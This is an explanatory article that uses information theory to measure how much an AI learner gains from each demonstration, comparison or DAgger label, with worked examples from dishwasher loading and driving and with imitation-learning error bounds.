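# Why Human Feedback Teaches AI Systems So Little per Interaction: Imitation, DAgger and Preference Learning

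## How do people teach a machine, and how is the information in a lesson measured?

Learning from human feedback is a family of machine-learning methods in which a person, the trainer, shows or tells an AI system, the learner, what to do. Engineers use these methods to train robots, self-driving cars, game-playing programs and chatbots. The main alternative is to write a reward function, a rule that turns each outcome into a number, and let the system search for behaviour that scores highly. In a video game, the score on the screen can serve as the reward. For most household chores, nobody knows how to write the rule, so a trainer has to demonstrate the chore or judge the learner's attempts. Each act of teaching conveys only a small amount of usable information, and information theory offers a way to measure it.

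### Three ways to teach a robot to load a dishwasher

Loading a dishwasher is a good example because the right way to do it depends on the dishwasher's owner. In *Transformers are Adaptable Task Planners*, Jain, Lin and colleagues (2022) built a simulated kitchen for this task, with seven kinds of dish and two racks. They defined a preference as an order for the seven kinds of dish and a choice of which rack to load first. Seven kinds of dish have 5,040 possible orders, and the choice of rack doubles that to 10,080 possible preferences.

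At each step, the robot faces a state, made up of which dishes are on the counter, what the racks hold, and whether the door is open. It then takes an action, such as picking up a mug and setting it in the top rack. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the task, and the horizon is the trajectory's length. A run in the simulated kitchen has a horizon of more than 30 steps.

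The owner can demonstrate the task to this robot by loading the dishwasher while the robot records. In behavioural cloning, training adjusts the policy until it predicts the trainer's action in each recorded state. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a small drone that learned to fly along forest trails this way. It trained on footage from cameras on a hiker, labelled with the direction the hiker walked. A cloned policy can drift into states that no demonstration covered, and theorists have bounded how fast its errors then accumulate.

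The robot can also load the dishwasher itself, with the owner naming the right action for each state it gets into. DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) repeats a cycle in which the learner acts, the trainer labels the states it reached, and the learner retrains on all the labels so far. Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, distinguish between methods that learn from finished recordings and interactive methods, such as DAgger, in which feedback arrives while the robot is acting.

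The owner can also watch two attempts and pick the better one, which is called a comparison. Engineers use many comparisons to fit a reward model, a network that scores behaviour in the owner's place. They usually do this with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two attempts' scores into the probability that the owner prefers one to the other. The learner then practises, using the reward model's scores as feedback.

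Robot companies now gather demonstrations by remote control. MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) describes how staff at the company Tau cleaned a reporter's apartment by steering robots from an office a few miles away. Tau keeps the video indefinitely to train later models unless the customer asks for deletion. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) reports that an operator can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. Recordings of those eight hours take up a lot of disk space, but measuring how much a robot can learn from them requires a different unit.

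### Bits, entropy and mutual information

Information is measured in bits, a unit that comes from telephone engineering. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) sets aside the meaning of messages and treats each one as a selection from a set of possible messages. A selection from M equally likely possibilities carries log₂ M bits, so the answer to a yes/no question carries one bit if both answers were equally likely. *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction* gives the example of a choice among 16 equally likely messages, which carries 4 bits because four yes/no answers have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. By the same formula, one of the 10,080 preferences in the simulated kitchen carries 13.3 bits.

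When some possibilities are likelier than others, the average is lower. Shannon's measure for this is the entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of possibility i. Suppose half of all owners put the salad bowl in position A, a quarter in B, and an eighth each in C and D. (The probabilities are Shannon's, the salad bowl is not.) The entropy is 1.75 bits, against 2 bits for four equally likely positions. A robot that asks "is it A?" first, then "is it B?", then "is it C?" will need 1.75 questions on average, because half the time it can stop after one.

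Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain. Shannon gives the example of a machine that computes the digits of π. Its endless output carries no information, because a second machine at the receiving end could compute the same digits.

Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. It is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy that remains after it. In symbols, with T for the task the trainer has in mind and A for the answer,

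$$I(T;A) = H(T) - H(T \mid A) = H(A) - H(A \mid T).$$

Shannon gives the example of a line that sends 1,000 binary symbols a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. About 990 symbols a second arrive correctly, but the line transmits only 919 bits a second, because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong and so is slightly unsure about all of them. If noise makes every received symbol a coin flip, about 500 symbols a second are still correct by chance, but the line transmits no information. The same calculation applies to a person who answers evenly balanced yes/no questions. A trainer who gets one answer in a hundred wrong conveys 0.92 bits per answer, and one who gets one in ten wrong conveys 0.53 bits. A trainer who has stopped paying attention and answers at random conveys no information, even though half the answers are right.

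The two forms of the equation each limit how much information an answer can convey. One limit is the learner's remaining uncertainty about the task, H(T). The other is the answer's own entropy, H(A), which is at most the logarithm of the number of answers the format allows.

Cui, Koppol and colleagues, in *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, apply this to teaching. They treat the trainer's feedback as a choice from a set of possible answers and measure an interaction by the expected drop in the learner's entropy once the choice is known. They assume the learner asks the best possible question for each type of interaction, so their figure is a best case. The number of possible answers varies widely by type. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a whole run allows two answers, or at most one bit. Rating ten segments of the run separately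 in this way allows 1,024 answers, or at most ten bits. Ranking four attempts allows 24 answers, or at most about 4.6 bits. A demonstration has no fixed list of answers, and the learner's own uncertainty limits how much information it can provide.

Their formula counts information about the learner's internal parameters. For a large network, this overstates the useful information, because many parameter settings produce exactly the same dishwasher loading, and bits that only distinguish between those settings are of no use to the owner. The quantity that matters for teaching is the yield, which is the mutual information between the trainer's answer and what the learner needs to know, in bits per interaction.

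### Record size, yield, use and rate

Yield is easily confused with the size of the recorded answer, the part of the yield that the training algorithm uses, and the information rate.

Five minutes of video at a million bits a second comes to 300 million bits. If the robot lacks only the owner's loading preference, the video's yield cannot exceed 13.3 bits. If the robot also already knows that owners finish one kind of dish before starting the next, the choice of rack carries 1 bit. The first kind of dish is one of seven and carries 2.8 bits, the next is one of six and carries 2.6, and so on down to the last kind, which carries nothing because only one is left. A second plate after the first also carries nothing. The entire yield therefore comes from seven decisions in a run of more than 30 steps. Tomorrow's video of the same owner loading the same dishes adds another 300 million bits to the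 disk but has a yield near zero, for the same reason as the digits of π.

This holds only for the preference. A robot that cannot yet grip a wet mug may learn a good deal from tomorrow's video, which is the sensible reading of the eight hours of coffee. MarketWatch points out that no archive exists of how hard to press on a mop or how best to hold a cup. A recording's yield depends on what is being taught, so one that is worthless for teaching the preference can still be useful for teaching grip.

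The gap between how much information feedback records and how much the learner gains from it is just as wide for language models. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) calculates the most information that several feedback formats can carry. A score from 1 to 10 can carry at most 3.3 bits, a reward that a network outputs as a 16-bit number can carry 16, and a text of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry about 17,600. A text would reach that limit only if every string of tokens, including gibberish, were equally likely. Shannon estimated that the structure of English determines roughly half of what people write, and much of the rest is choice of phrasing, which gives the learner little information about the verdict.

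*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) makes a similar distinction for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and receives rewards. The model produces k new attempts at each problem. These can contain a lot of text, but most of it is noise. The relevant information is in the rewards, and if each attempt only passes or fails, k attempts provide at most k bits.

Training may then fail to use all the information it gets. Processing an answer cannot add information about the trainer's wishes, but it can lose some. For instance, a learner that keeps only a picture of the finished load cannot tell which rack the owner filled first, so it loses 1 of the 13.3 bits, although the video contained it. Jain and colleagues designed their model to take in the whole sequence for this reason. After pre-training it on 80 demonstrations of each of seven preferences, they gave it a single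 demonstration of a new preference. They scored the result by how closely the number of dishes in each rack matched the demonstrator's, with 1 as a perfect match. The model scored 0.54 on new preferences and 0.62 on familiar ones. A demonstration that includes all seven kinds of dish contains the whole preference, so the difference of 0.08 seems to reflect information that the model failed to extract. Most of the gap between 0.62 and 1 probably has more to do with the difficulty of loading a dishwasher at all.

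The information rate is the yield divided by the trainer's time, and it can reverse a ranking by yield. Suppose the five-minute demonstration yields the full 13.3 bits, while choosing between two loading plans on a screen takes ten seconds and yields half a bit. The demonstration then conveys more than 25 times as much per interaction, but the two are about level per second, at 0.044 bits for the demonstration and 0.05 for the comparison. For robots that work alongside people, *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the number of answers, the time per query and the information value of each answer as separate measures. It also lists cognitive load, which neither the number of answers nor the time captures, as a direct measure of effort.

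Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) write in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* that numerical rewards carry little information, while demonstrations take effort and may carry more than the learner needs. In their example, a robot unloading the dishwasher lacks only one fact, and pointing at the right drawer can be enough if the robot already understands pointing. With eight equally likely drawers, a two-second gesture yields 3 bits, at more than thirty times the rate of the five-minute demonstration.

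### The information budget

Yield makes it possible to put a floor under the amount of teaching a task requires. Suppose the trainer has one of M equally likely tasks in mind. The learner starts with log₂ M bits of uncertainty and has to end with none. If no interaction yields more than C bits on average, whatever came before it, then n interactions yield at most n × C bits. Hence

$$n \ge \frac{\log_2 M}{C}.$$

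(The phrase "low-bandwidth oversight" has a different meaning in work on amplification, a scheme in which an overseer answers hard questions with the help of AI assistants: there the designers narrow what the overseer sees on purpose, to keep out inputs that might corrupt the overseer's judgement.)

For 1,048,576 possible tasks, log₂ M is 20. With perfect yes/no answers C is 1, so the learner needs at least 20 answers, as in the game of twenty questions. Nineteen yes/no answers have only 524,288 possible combinations, so after 19 questions the learner can name the right task at most half the time, whatever method it uses. For the 10,080 dishwasher preferences the minimum is 14 answers, and with 13 the learner is right at most 81 per cent of the time.

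To reach the minimum, a learner must ask questions that each rule out about half of the remaining possibilities. A learner that only asks "is it exactly this one?" is told "no" almost every time. Its first question yields about 0.00002 bits, and it needs around half a million questions on average.

*Active Inference for Interaction-Mediated Control of a High-Dimensional Robotic Arm* (2026) includes a case in which a program must find a hidden choice of two targets out of four. The six possible pairs are equally likely at the start, so the uncertainty is 2.58 bits. The program scores each candidate question by the mutual information between the hidden pair and the yes/no reply. If the replies are always truthful and the questions take the form "is target 1 in the pair?", the first reply yields one bit, because three of the six pairs contain target 1. Asking about target 2 then separates one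 of the three remaining pairs from the other two and yields 0.92 bits. A third of the time, this identifies the hidden pair. Otherwise the program needs one more question, worth one bit, which adds 0.67 bits on average. The contributions sum to the original 2.58 bits, apart from rounding. The program asks 2.67 questions on average and never more than three.

If the trainer gets one answer in ten wrong, C drops to 0.53 bits and the minimum number of answers needed to identify one of a million tasks rises from 20 to 38. Shannon proved that coding can make errors as rare as one likes at any transmission rate below the channel's capacity, but the proof relies on very long messages. A trainer answers only a few dozen questions, so in practice more than 38 answers would be needed.

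The effective value of M also depends on the learner's prior, meaning whatever it already assumes or knows, and on how exact the result must be. If half of all owners use one of 16 common arrangements, and the rest are spread evenly over the others, the uncertainty about a new owner is 9.6 bits instead of 13.3 before the owner has done anything. If each arrangement the robot might choose would satisfy ten different preferences, the learner doesn't have to identify the exact preference, and the minimum number of answers falls from 14 to 10.

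The format of the answer is only one of the limits on C. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) models the trainer as a communication channel with two stages. The person first forms a judgement based on what they want, then turns that judgement into feedback. The channel can carry no more information than its narrower stage, so replacing a thumbs up or down with a ten-point scale doesn't help if the trainer hasn't worked out which arrangement is better.

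The same limit applies to reward models. A data set of 100,000 yes/no comparisons can convey at most 100,000 bits about what people want, or 12.5 kilobytes, about the size of a 2,000-word text file. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove more generally that if the designer's wishes reach the reward model only through a message of k bits, the mutual information between the true reward and the learned one cannot exceed k bits. They also argue that a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective about outcomes would need an impractically large number of bits from its designer to stay safe. That argument depends heavily on their assumption about the prior, which is that even the best objective written without any information from the designer leads to outcomes worth close to nothing once a very capable system pursues it. A learner that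 starts out with a good idea of what people want would break that assumption and need fewer bits.

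## How much does one more demonstration tell the learner?

A demonstration can contain thousands of recorded actions, but the learner gains information only from the ones it could not already predict. This is easy to measure in behavioural cloning, because the training loss is already in bits.

### A label is worth its surprise

Behavioural cloning treats each recorded action as a label for the state in which the trainer took it. The policy gives every possible action in that state a probability, and training adjusts the policy to make the trainer's actions as probable as possible. The standard measure of how far it falls short is the log loss,

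$$L(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2\frac{1}{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})},$$

where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability of action a in state s, n is the number of demonstrations, and T (which stood for the task in the earlier formulas) is now the horizon. A label to which the policy gave probability p adds −log₂ p bits to the sum. This is the label's surprise.

Suppose a car learns from a human driver. On a straight road, the learner assigns "straight" a probability of 95 per cent, so seeing the driver go straight provides 0.07 bits of information. At a fork where the learner assigns equal probability to three turns, seeing the driver's choice provides 1.58 bits. A swerve with a predicted probability of one in a thousand would provide about 10 bits.

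A label's surprise measures information because it depends on the share of candidate policies the label rules out. Suppose the learner is choosing between 100 equally likely policies, each of which prescribes one action per state, and 95 of them go straight here. When the driver goes straight, the learner discards the other five, and its uncertainty drops from log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits to log₂ 95 = 6.57. Each label's surprise equals the drop in uncertainty it causes, so the total over any number of drives cannot exceed the initial 6.64 bits.

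Surprise overstates what the learner gains when the trainer chooses at random. If an owner picks at random whether to pick up a mug or a glass first, the learner gets one bit of surprise every time, but the choice doesn't help it predict the next run. Average surprise is the entropy H(A) of the label, and the information a demonstration yields is that entropy minus the part that comes from the trainer's own randomness.

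Most recorded driving is on straight road. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports that straight driving makes up 73.9 per cent of nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives. The researchers tested a rule that keeps the car at its current speed and direction. Over the next three seconds, the rule's path was on average 0.83 metres from the human driver's, compared with 1.03 metres for UniAD, a system that plans from camera images, when UniAD had no direct information about the car's own motion. But the rule's path ran into the edge of the road 8.6 per cent of the time, against 1.9 per cent for UniAD. Only a minority of labels teach a car to stay on the road, so an average over all labels mostly measures how closely it matches straight driving.

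### Most of the digits in a precise action are noise

Steering angles and grip forces vary continuously, so a recorder can store them to as many digits as the sensor allows. Many of those digits come from the unsteadiness of the trainer's hand. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) models each recorded action as the trainer's intended action plus an error.

The size of the error limits the yield. When people try to hold a steady force, its standard deviation is typically less than 6 per cent of the force, according to studies cited in *Neural Control Adaptation to Motor Noise Manipulation*. Suppose a trainer is showing a robot how hard to press on a mop. The learner expects the intended force to be around 10 newtons, give or take 2, and the trainer's hand wavers by 0.5. If both spreads follow a bell curve, one reading yields

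$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{2^2}{0.5^2}\right)\approx 2.0 \text{ bits}$$

about the intended force. A sensor that records to a thousandth of a newton stores about 13 bits per reading, of which 11 describe the wobble. One more decimal place adds 3.3 bits, all of them noise. Repeated readings help less and less. Fifty readings of the same press yield 4.8 bits in total, even if the wobble in each is independent of the others.

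Robot demonstrations have the same problem. *Frequency-Guided Action Diffusion via Sub-Frequency Manifold Traversal* (Wang, 2026) lists jerks, pauses and jitter as the usual noise. *Hierarchical Policy Learning via Spectral Decomposition* (2026) simulates an operator's noise as fast fluctuations on top of the slow movement that performs the task, which suggests that smoothing would remove it. But smoothing could also remove useful movement. *Force variability is mostly not motor noise* (Nagamori, Laine and colleagues, 2021) found that the two mechanisms usually blamed for motor noise cannot explain most of the variation in muscle force. If some of the unexplained variation is a response to the task, such as a correction when the mop slips, a robot should learn it.

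Recording more often makes each label even less informative. Many robot models divide the range of each action value into 256 bins, so each value takes 8 bits. A two-armed robot folding a shirt records 14 such values 50 times a second, or 700 values and 5,600 bits per second. In *FAST*, Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) compressed these recordings with the method behind JPEG images, which represents a signal as a sum of slow and fast waves and drops the negligible ones. One second of shirt folding then took 53 symbols from a vocabulary of 1,024, or at most 530 bits, at comparable accuracy. Recordings made at rates from 5 to 50 times a second all compressed to between 20 and 30 symbols per arm per second, so the extra samples added little information.

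The redundancy also interferes with training. Pertsch and colleagues trained a small model to draw a smooth curve through four given points, sampled at between 25 and 800 steps. The curves stayed the same, but the model's predictions got worse as the steps got finer, until it only repeated its first value. At 800 steps, each value is almost the same as the one before, so copying the previous value gives a low log loss and leaves little for training to correct.

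Engineers still have a good reason to record at high rates. According to *Learning High-Frequency Continuous Action Chunks in Latent Space* (2026), real robots typically need policies trained and run at around 60 actions a second to move smoothly. The extra labels make the movement smoother but add little information about what the owner wants.

### The error falls with trajectories, not labels

Learning theory has a standard guarantee for cloning. Let Π be the set of candidate policies and |Π| their number, and suppose the trainer follows one of them without any randomness. Take a wrong candidate that departs from the trainer's behaviour somewhere in a share q of runs. The chance that n demonstrations all fail to expose it is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−qn). The chance that any candidate this bad survives is therefore at most |Π|e^(−qn). Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for q gives

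$$q=\frac{\ln(20\,|\Pi|)}{n},$$

so the error falls as log|Π|/n. With 1,048,576 candidates, about 1,690 demonstrations are enough to bring the share of runs with a disagreement below 1 per cent. With two candidates the formula gives 369. Half a million times as many candidates need less than five times as many demonstrations.

In this formula n counts trajectories. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the labels within a trajectory depend on one another, so the 1,000 labels in a 1,000-step demonstration do not make the error fall a thousand times faster. They note that the log|Π|/n rate is tight even with only two candidate policies.

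For example, suppose the dishwasher robot has two candidates for what its owner wants, which differ only in whether a cracked glass goes in the rack or in the bin. One run in 100 includes a cracked glass, and the recorder stores each run as 1,000 labeled steps. In the other 99 runs, both candidates predict every label perfectly, so the surprise is zero. In the run with the cracked glass, a single label shows which candidate is right. On average, the owner provides 100 demonstrations, or 100,000 labels, to convey one bit. That is 0.01 bits per demonstration and 0.00001 bits per label.

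That is only the average, and after 100 demonstrations there is still a 37 per cent chance that no cracked glass has turned up. It takes 299 demonstrations to bring this below 5 per cent. Recording at twice the rate doubles the number of labels but does not change these figures. Asking the owner "what about cracked glasses?" would get the bit in one answer.

Not knowing also does little harm in this case. A robot that guesses will mishandle the cracked glass in half of the runs that include one, or one run in 200. That error rate is tolerable for a cracked glass, but not if the rare state is a child stepping into the road. The guarantee then requires many more demonstrations, because it limits how often the learner errs without giving more weight to serious errors.

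### How small errors compound

So far the learner has only had to predict the trainer's actions in states that the trainer reached. Once it acts by itself, its own actions determine which states come next. A car that drifts slightly towards the kerb reaches a position that no demonstration included, so it is more likely to err again and drift further, a problem called compounding error.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the horizon. As restated in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), their bound is

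$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon.$$

J is the expected total cost of a run, with at most one unit of cost per step, π* is the trainer's policy, and ε is the learner's rate of mistakes in the states that the trainer visits. The chance that the first mistake happens at any given step is at most about ε, and in the worst case every remaining step then goes wrong too. On average about T/2 steps remain, so adding up the T possible times of the first mistake gives about T²ε/2, which is within the bound.

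Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example in which mistakes do grow quadratically with length. A program learns to predict each output from the correct previous one. When it runs by itself, it has to use its own previous output, so after one slip every later output is wrong until a second slip corrects it. If mistakes were independent, an error rate of one in a thousand would produce an expected 0.1 mistakes over 100 steps. In this example the expected number is 4.7. Over 200 steps it is 17.7, nearly four times as many.

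A low error rate on recorded demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that a robot will finish the job. For this reason, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends trials of the full task as well as the usual check on held-out data. DAgger addresses the problem by having the trainer label the states that the learner itself reaches.

### How cloning can avoid the quadratic cost

If we combine the two results, so that the error rate per step falls as log|Π|/n and the total loss is T² times that rate, then doubling the length of a task quadruples the number of demonstrations needed to keep the loss the same. For years, researchers saw this as a basic weakness of cloning.

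Foster and colleagues showed that the estimate is too pessimistic for cloning with the log loss. They count whole trajectories instead of steps, and ask how often the learner and the trainer would disagree at least once in a run. Until the first disagreement, both are in exactly the same states, so it makes no difference which of them is in control. The distribution shift that causes compounding error drops out of the calculation. If R is the most reward a run can earn, a disagreement costs at most R, and the expected shortfall is at most

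$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability 1 − δ. With one point available per step, R equals T and the shortfall grows in proportion to the horizon. As a share of the total score, it does not grow at all.

The older estimate combined two worst cases that cannot occur together here. The error rate per step can reach log|Π|/n only if the learner goes wrong at nearly every step of the runs it gets wrong, whereas multiplying by T² is justified only if it goes wrong at a single recorded step and everything after that follows from the one mistake.

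The result depends on three conditions:

- The set of candidates must include the trainer's policy. If no setting of the learner's network can reproduce what the trainer does, some error remains however many demonstrations there are, and it can still compound.
- The number of candidates must not grow with the horizon. This holds if the learner uses the same network at every step. With a separate policy for each step, log|Π| grows in proportion to T and the quadratic cost returns.
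- The trainer must always take the same action in the same state. For a trainer who acts partly at random, the shortfall is of the order of T√(log|Π|/n) in the worst case, so the number of demonstrations again grows with T².

Human trainers routinely break the third condition. The same driver passes a parked van closely one day and leaves a wide gap the next. Foster and colleagues prove that the worst case for random trainers also holds for interactive methods, although the growth becomes linear again if no single action changes the rest of the run by much. Counting mismatched actions gives the same guarantee as the log loss when the trainer is consistent and the learner fits the demonstrations perfectly. The log loss guarantee also survives an imperfect fit and extends to random trainers. These results all measure the trainer's effort by the number of trajectories. *Interactive and Hybrid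 Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) measures it by the number of labels instead, and by that measure interactive methods can do better.

Foster and colleagues also ran experiments on tasks that can be made longer without becoming harder. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure must keep walking right. BeamRider is an Atari shooting game with nine possible actions. The researchers varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that the trainer's total stayed the same. For a given number of demonstrations, the learner's shortfall in Walker2d was about the same at every horizon, and in BeamRider it fell slightly as runs got longer. The longest demonstrations had ten times as many labels as the shortest, but in Walker2d the extra labels were just enough to keep the learner performing equally well over a longer walk.

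In two other tasks, longer runs did hurt. In a language task, the learner had to close a series of open brackets in the right order, and its shortfall grew with the number of brackets to close. In a simple car-racing game, the effect was mild. Foster and colleagues attribute both results to the policy becoming more complicated as the task gets longer. A rough measure of the trainer network's complexity did rise much more in the bracket task than in the racing game.

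The trainers in all these experiments were neural networks. In Walker2d and BeamRider, the researchers made them deterministic by always taking the most likely or average action, and gave the learner the same architecture. These two experiments are a fair test of the theorem because its conditions hold by design. We can learn much less from them about a person with a joystick, whose hands are unsteady, whose habits change, and who may react to things the robot's cameras don't show.

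### Continuous actions bring the difficulty back

The 2024 argument relies on the learner matching the trainer's action exactly. This is possible when the action is one of nine joystick positions, but not when it is a steering angle, because the learner's angle will always differ slightly from the trainer's, if only in the fifth decimal place. The two then disagree in every run, usually at the first step, so a guarantee based on how often they disagree is useless.

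*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in some control problems, the learner's error when it acts by itself exceeds its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon, which is far worse than quadratic growth. If a deviation grows by 10% at every step, for example, a millimetre becomes nearly 14 metres after 100 steps. The error can grow this way even when the trainer's behaviour is smooth and consistent and the system is stable, meaning that small disturbances die out. The result holds for any method that learns only from the trainer's demonstrations and produces a similarly smooth and simple policy.

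The proof again uses two candidates, each a trainer paired with a physical system. Each trainer's policy keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. The learner can't tell from the demonstrations which pair is real. If it did nothing, it would be safe in both systems but imitate badly, and if it imitates well, it destabilises one of them. As with the cracked glass, the missing information is the answer to a single yes/no question, but here the wrong answer ruins the whole run. In a simulation of one such system, ordinary cloning started out closer to the trainer than random actions did but ended up further away.

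These are worst cases. Walker2d also has continuous actions, but its learners' error did not grow between 50 and 500 steps. However, Simchowitz and colleagues show that when the physical system is unstable without the trainer's control, no method can avoid exponential growth in error on some problems using only ordinary demonstrations.

One way to make exact matches possible again is to round actions into bins, as many robot models already do. Cao and Xie (2026) show in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that, for log-loss cloning, the rounding error grows only polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable and the binned policy changes smoothly from state to state. More demonstrations do not remove this error, because the robot carries out the rounded action while the trainer carried out the exact one.

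Action chunking can also reduce compounding error. The policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out without observing the state in between, so a 1,000-step task in chunks of ten has only 100 decisions at which an error can feed back. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues proved that sufficiently long chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially when the system is stable by itself. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes compounding error as a common justification for long chunks. However, the robot cannot react to anything that happens during a chunk.

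For systems that are unstable without control, the demonstrations have to be collected differently. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues add random noise to the trainer's actions during some of the demonstrations and record how the trainer responds. A skilled trainer who is never disturbed stays on course, so the recording contains no examples of recovery, which the learner needs once it starts to drift. The noise pushes the run into states where the learner cannot yet predict the right action, so the learner gains more from each label there. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, sufficiently strong noise worked about as well as more elaborate methods that repeatedly query the trainer.

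## Does labelling the learner's own mistakes yield more?

DAgger gets labels in unfamiliar states without adding noise to the trainer's actions. The learner acts, so its own mistakes determine which states the trainer labels.

### How DAgger works

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger as a repeated cycle:

1. The trainer demonstrates the task and the learner trains on the recordings, as in behavioural cloning.
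2. The learner performs the task with its current policy, and a recorder stores every state it reaches.
3. The trainer names the right action for each of those states. In the basic version nobody carries these actions out, so a car that is drifting towards the kerb keeps drifting while the trainer labels each state "steer left".
4. The program adds the new labels to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
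5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds. The program then keeps whichever policy does best in validation.

The first policies perform poorly and reach many states that a better policy would avoid. Ross and colleagues therefore offer the option of letting the trainer control the system for some of the steps, with a smaller share each round. They found that the plain version often works best.

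Their guarantee uses an error rate ε measured in the states that the learner itself reaches. It also uses the price of recovering from one error, u, which is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost of a run if the trainer takes over immediately afterwards. The bound is

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon.$$

To see why, imagine that the trainer takes over for the last step of the run, then the last two, and so on until the trainer controls all of it. Each extension replaces one of the learner's choices with the trainer's. This changes the cost only if the two choices differ, which happens with average probability ε, and the change is then at most u. There are T extensions, so the total change in cost is at most uTε.

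Suppose a run has 600 steps, the learner errs on one step in a thousand, and each error adds at most u = 5 units of loss. The total extra loss is then at most 3 units, compared with 360 under the T²ε bound for cloning. The improvement depends on u, which is small when a driver can get back to the middle of the lane within a few steps. Beside a cliff, one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, so u can be as large as T and the bound becomes quadratic again.

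The formula also doesn't determine how small ε will be. Ross and colleagues prove that after roughly T rounds, at least one of the policies has an error rate close to that of the best single policy for all the collected states. The proof assumes unlimited runs in each round and a loss function with a convenient shape. If no candidate policy can handle both ordinary driving and recoveries, even the best one has a high error rate. *Physical AI* points out that these bounds do not guarantee good performance from finite data.

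### One useful label among 600

Suppose a self-driving car is near the kerb and three actions are equally likely to be right: steering back gently, steering back sharply, or braking. If the trainer always stays in the middle of the lane, even a thousand demonstrations give no information about which is right. Once the car drifts to the kerb itself, a single label from the trainer identifies the right action and provides 1.58 bits of information.

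The other labels from the same run yield far less. A 30-second drive at 20 actions a second passes through 600 states, and DAgger requests a label for each. If the car drifts towards the kerb for one second, 20 of the labels cover the drift. The first shows how the car should respond, and the other 19 repeat it. The remaining 580 confirm that the car should do what it was already doing. The average is 0.0026 bits per label.

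At two seconds per label, the trainer spends 20 minutes labelling a 30-second drive. The information rate is 0.0013 bits a second, compared with 0.044 for the dishwasher demonstration. If the trainer had labelled only the one useful state, the rate would have been 0.8.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) also object in *Expert Intervention Learning* that DAgger requests a label at every state the learner visits, that many of these labels are redundant, and that providing them is mentally demanding.

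### Counting runs or counting labels

Whether interaction helps depends on how we measure the teacher's effort. Foster and colleagues counted whole trajectories and showed that no interactive method can beat log-loss cloning in general. By that count, labelling one state of a learner's run takes as much effort as labelling all 600 or giving a full demonstration.

Li and Zhang count labelled states instead. STAGGER, their version of DAgger, uses one label per round. The learner performs a run, the program picks one state from that run at random, the trainer labels it, and the learner updates before the next run. Labelling a full run delays this update, so the trainer keeps labelling the mistakes of an outdated policy.

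Li and Zhang compare STAGGER's guarantee with the one for cloning, whose shortfall after n demonstrations is at most of the order of R ln|Π|/n, with R as the most reward a run can earn. With m interactive labels, STAGGER's shortfall is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\mu T\ln|\Pi|}{m},$$

where μ is the price of recovering from one error, as u was for DAgger, now measured in lost reward.

To compare the two on the same budget, let C be the cost of an interactive label divided by the cost of a label in an ordinary demonstration. (C no longer stands for the limit on yield.) The budget for m interactive labels then covers Cm/T demonstrations, which makes cloning's bound RT ln|Π|/(Cm). STAGGER's bound is smaller if C is below R/μ. Since both formulas leave out constants, Li and Zhang require C to be well below R/μ.

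Suppose the 30-second drive earns one point per step, so R is 600, and a mistake loses at most 6 points, so μ is 6. Interactive labels are then worth collecting even if each takes up to 100 times as long as a demonstrated one. A demonstrated label takes a twentieth of a second and an interactive one takes two seconds, so C is 40 and STAGGER's guarantee is 2.5 times better (100/40). On the cliff edge, μ equals R and the limit falls from 100 to 1, so interactive labels have no advantage even if they take no longer than demonstrated ones.

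The two results therefore don't contradict each other. For a trainer who labels states one at a time, Li and Zhang's count is closer to the real effort, but it leaves out the robot's time. STAGGER uses a full run to obtain each label. Ignoring that time is reasonable in a simulator, but on a real robot someone has to reset the scene after every run. Like the cloning guarantee, their proof requires a consistent trainer whose policy is among the candidates.

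Li and Zhang tested STAGGER on four walking and running robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, using neural networks as trainers and runs of 1,000 steps. On several tasks, STAGGER matched or beat cloning with half as many labels. The advantage was larger on the harder tasks than on the two easier ones, Ant and Hopper. On Walker, they judge that interaction would still be worthwhile if each interactive label took three times as much effort as a demonstrated one. That factor of three is far below the 40 in the driving example, so a trainer who needs two seconds per label might do better to demonstrate.

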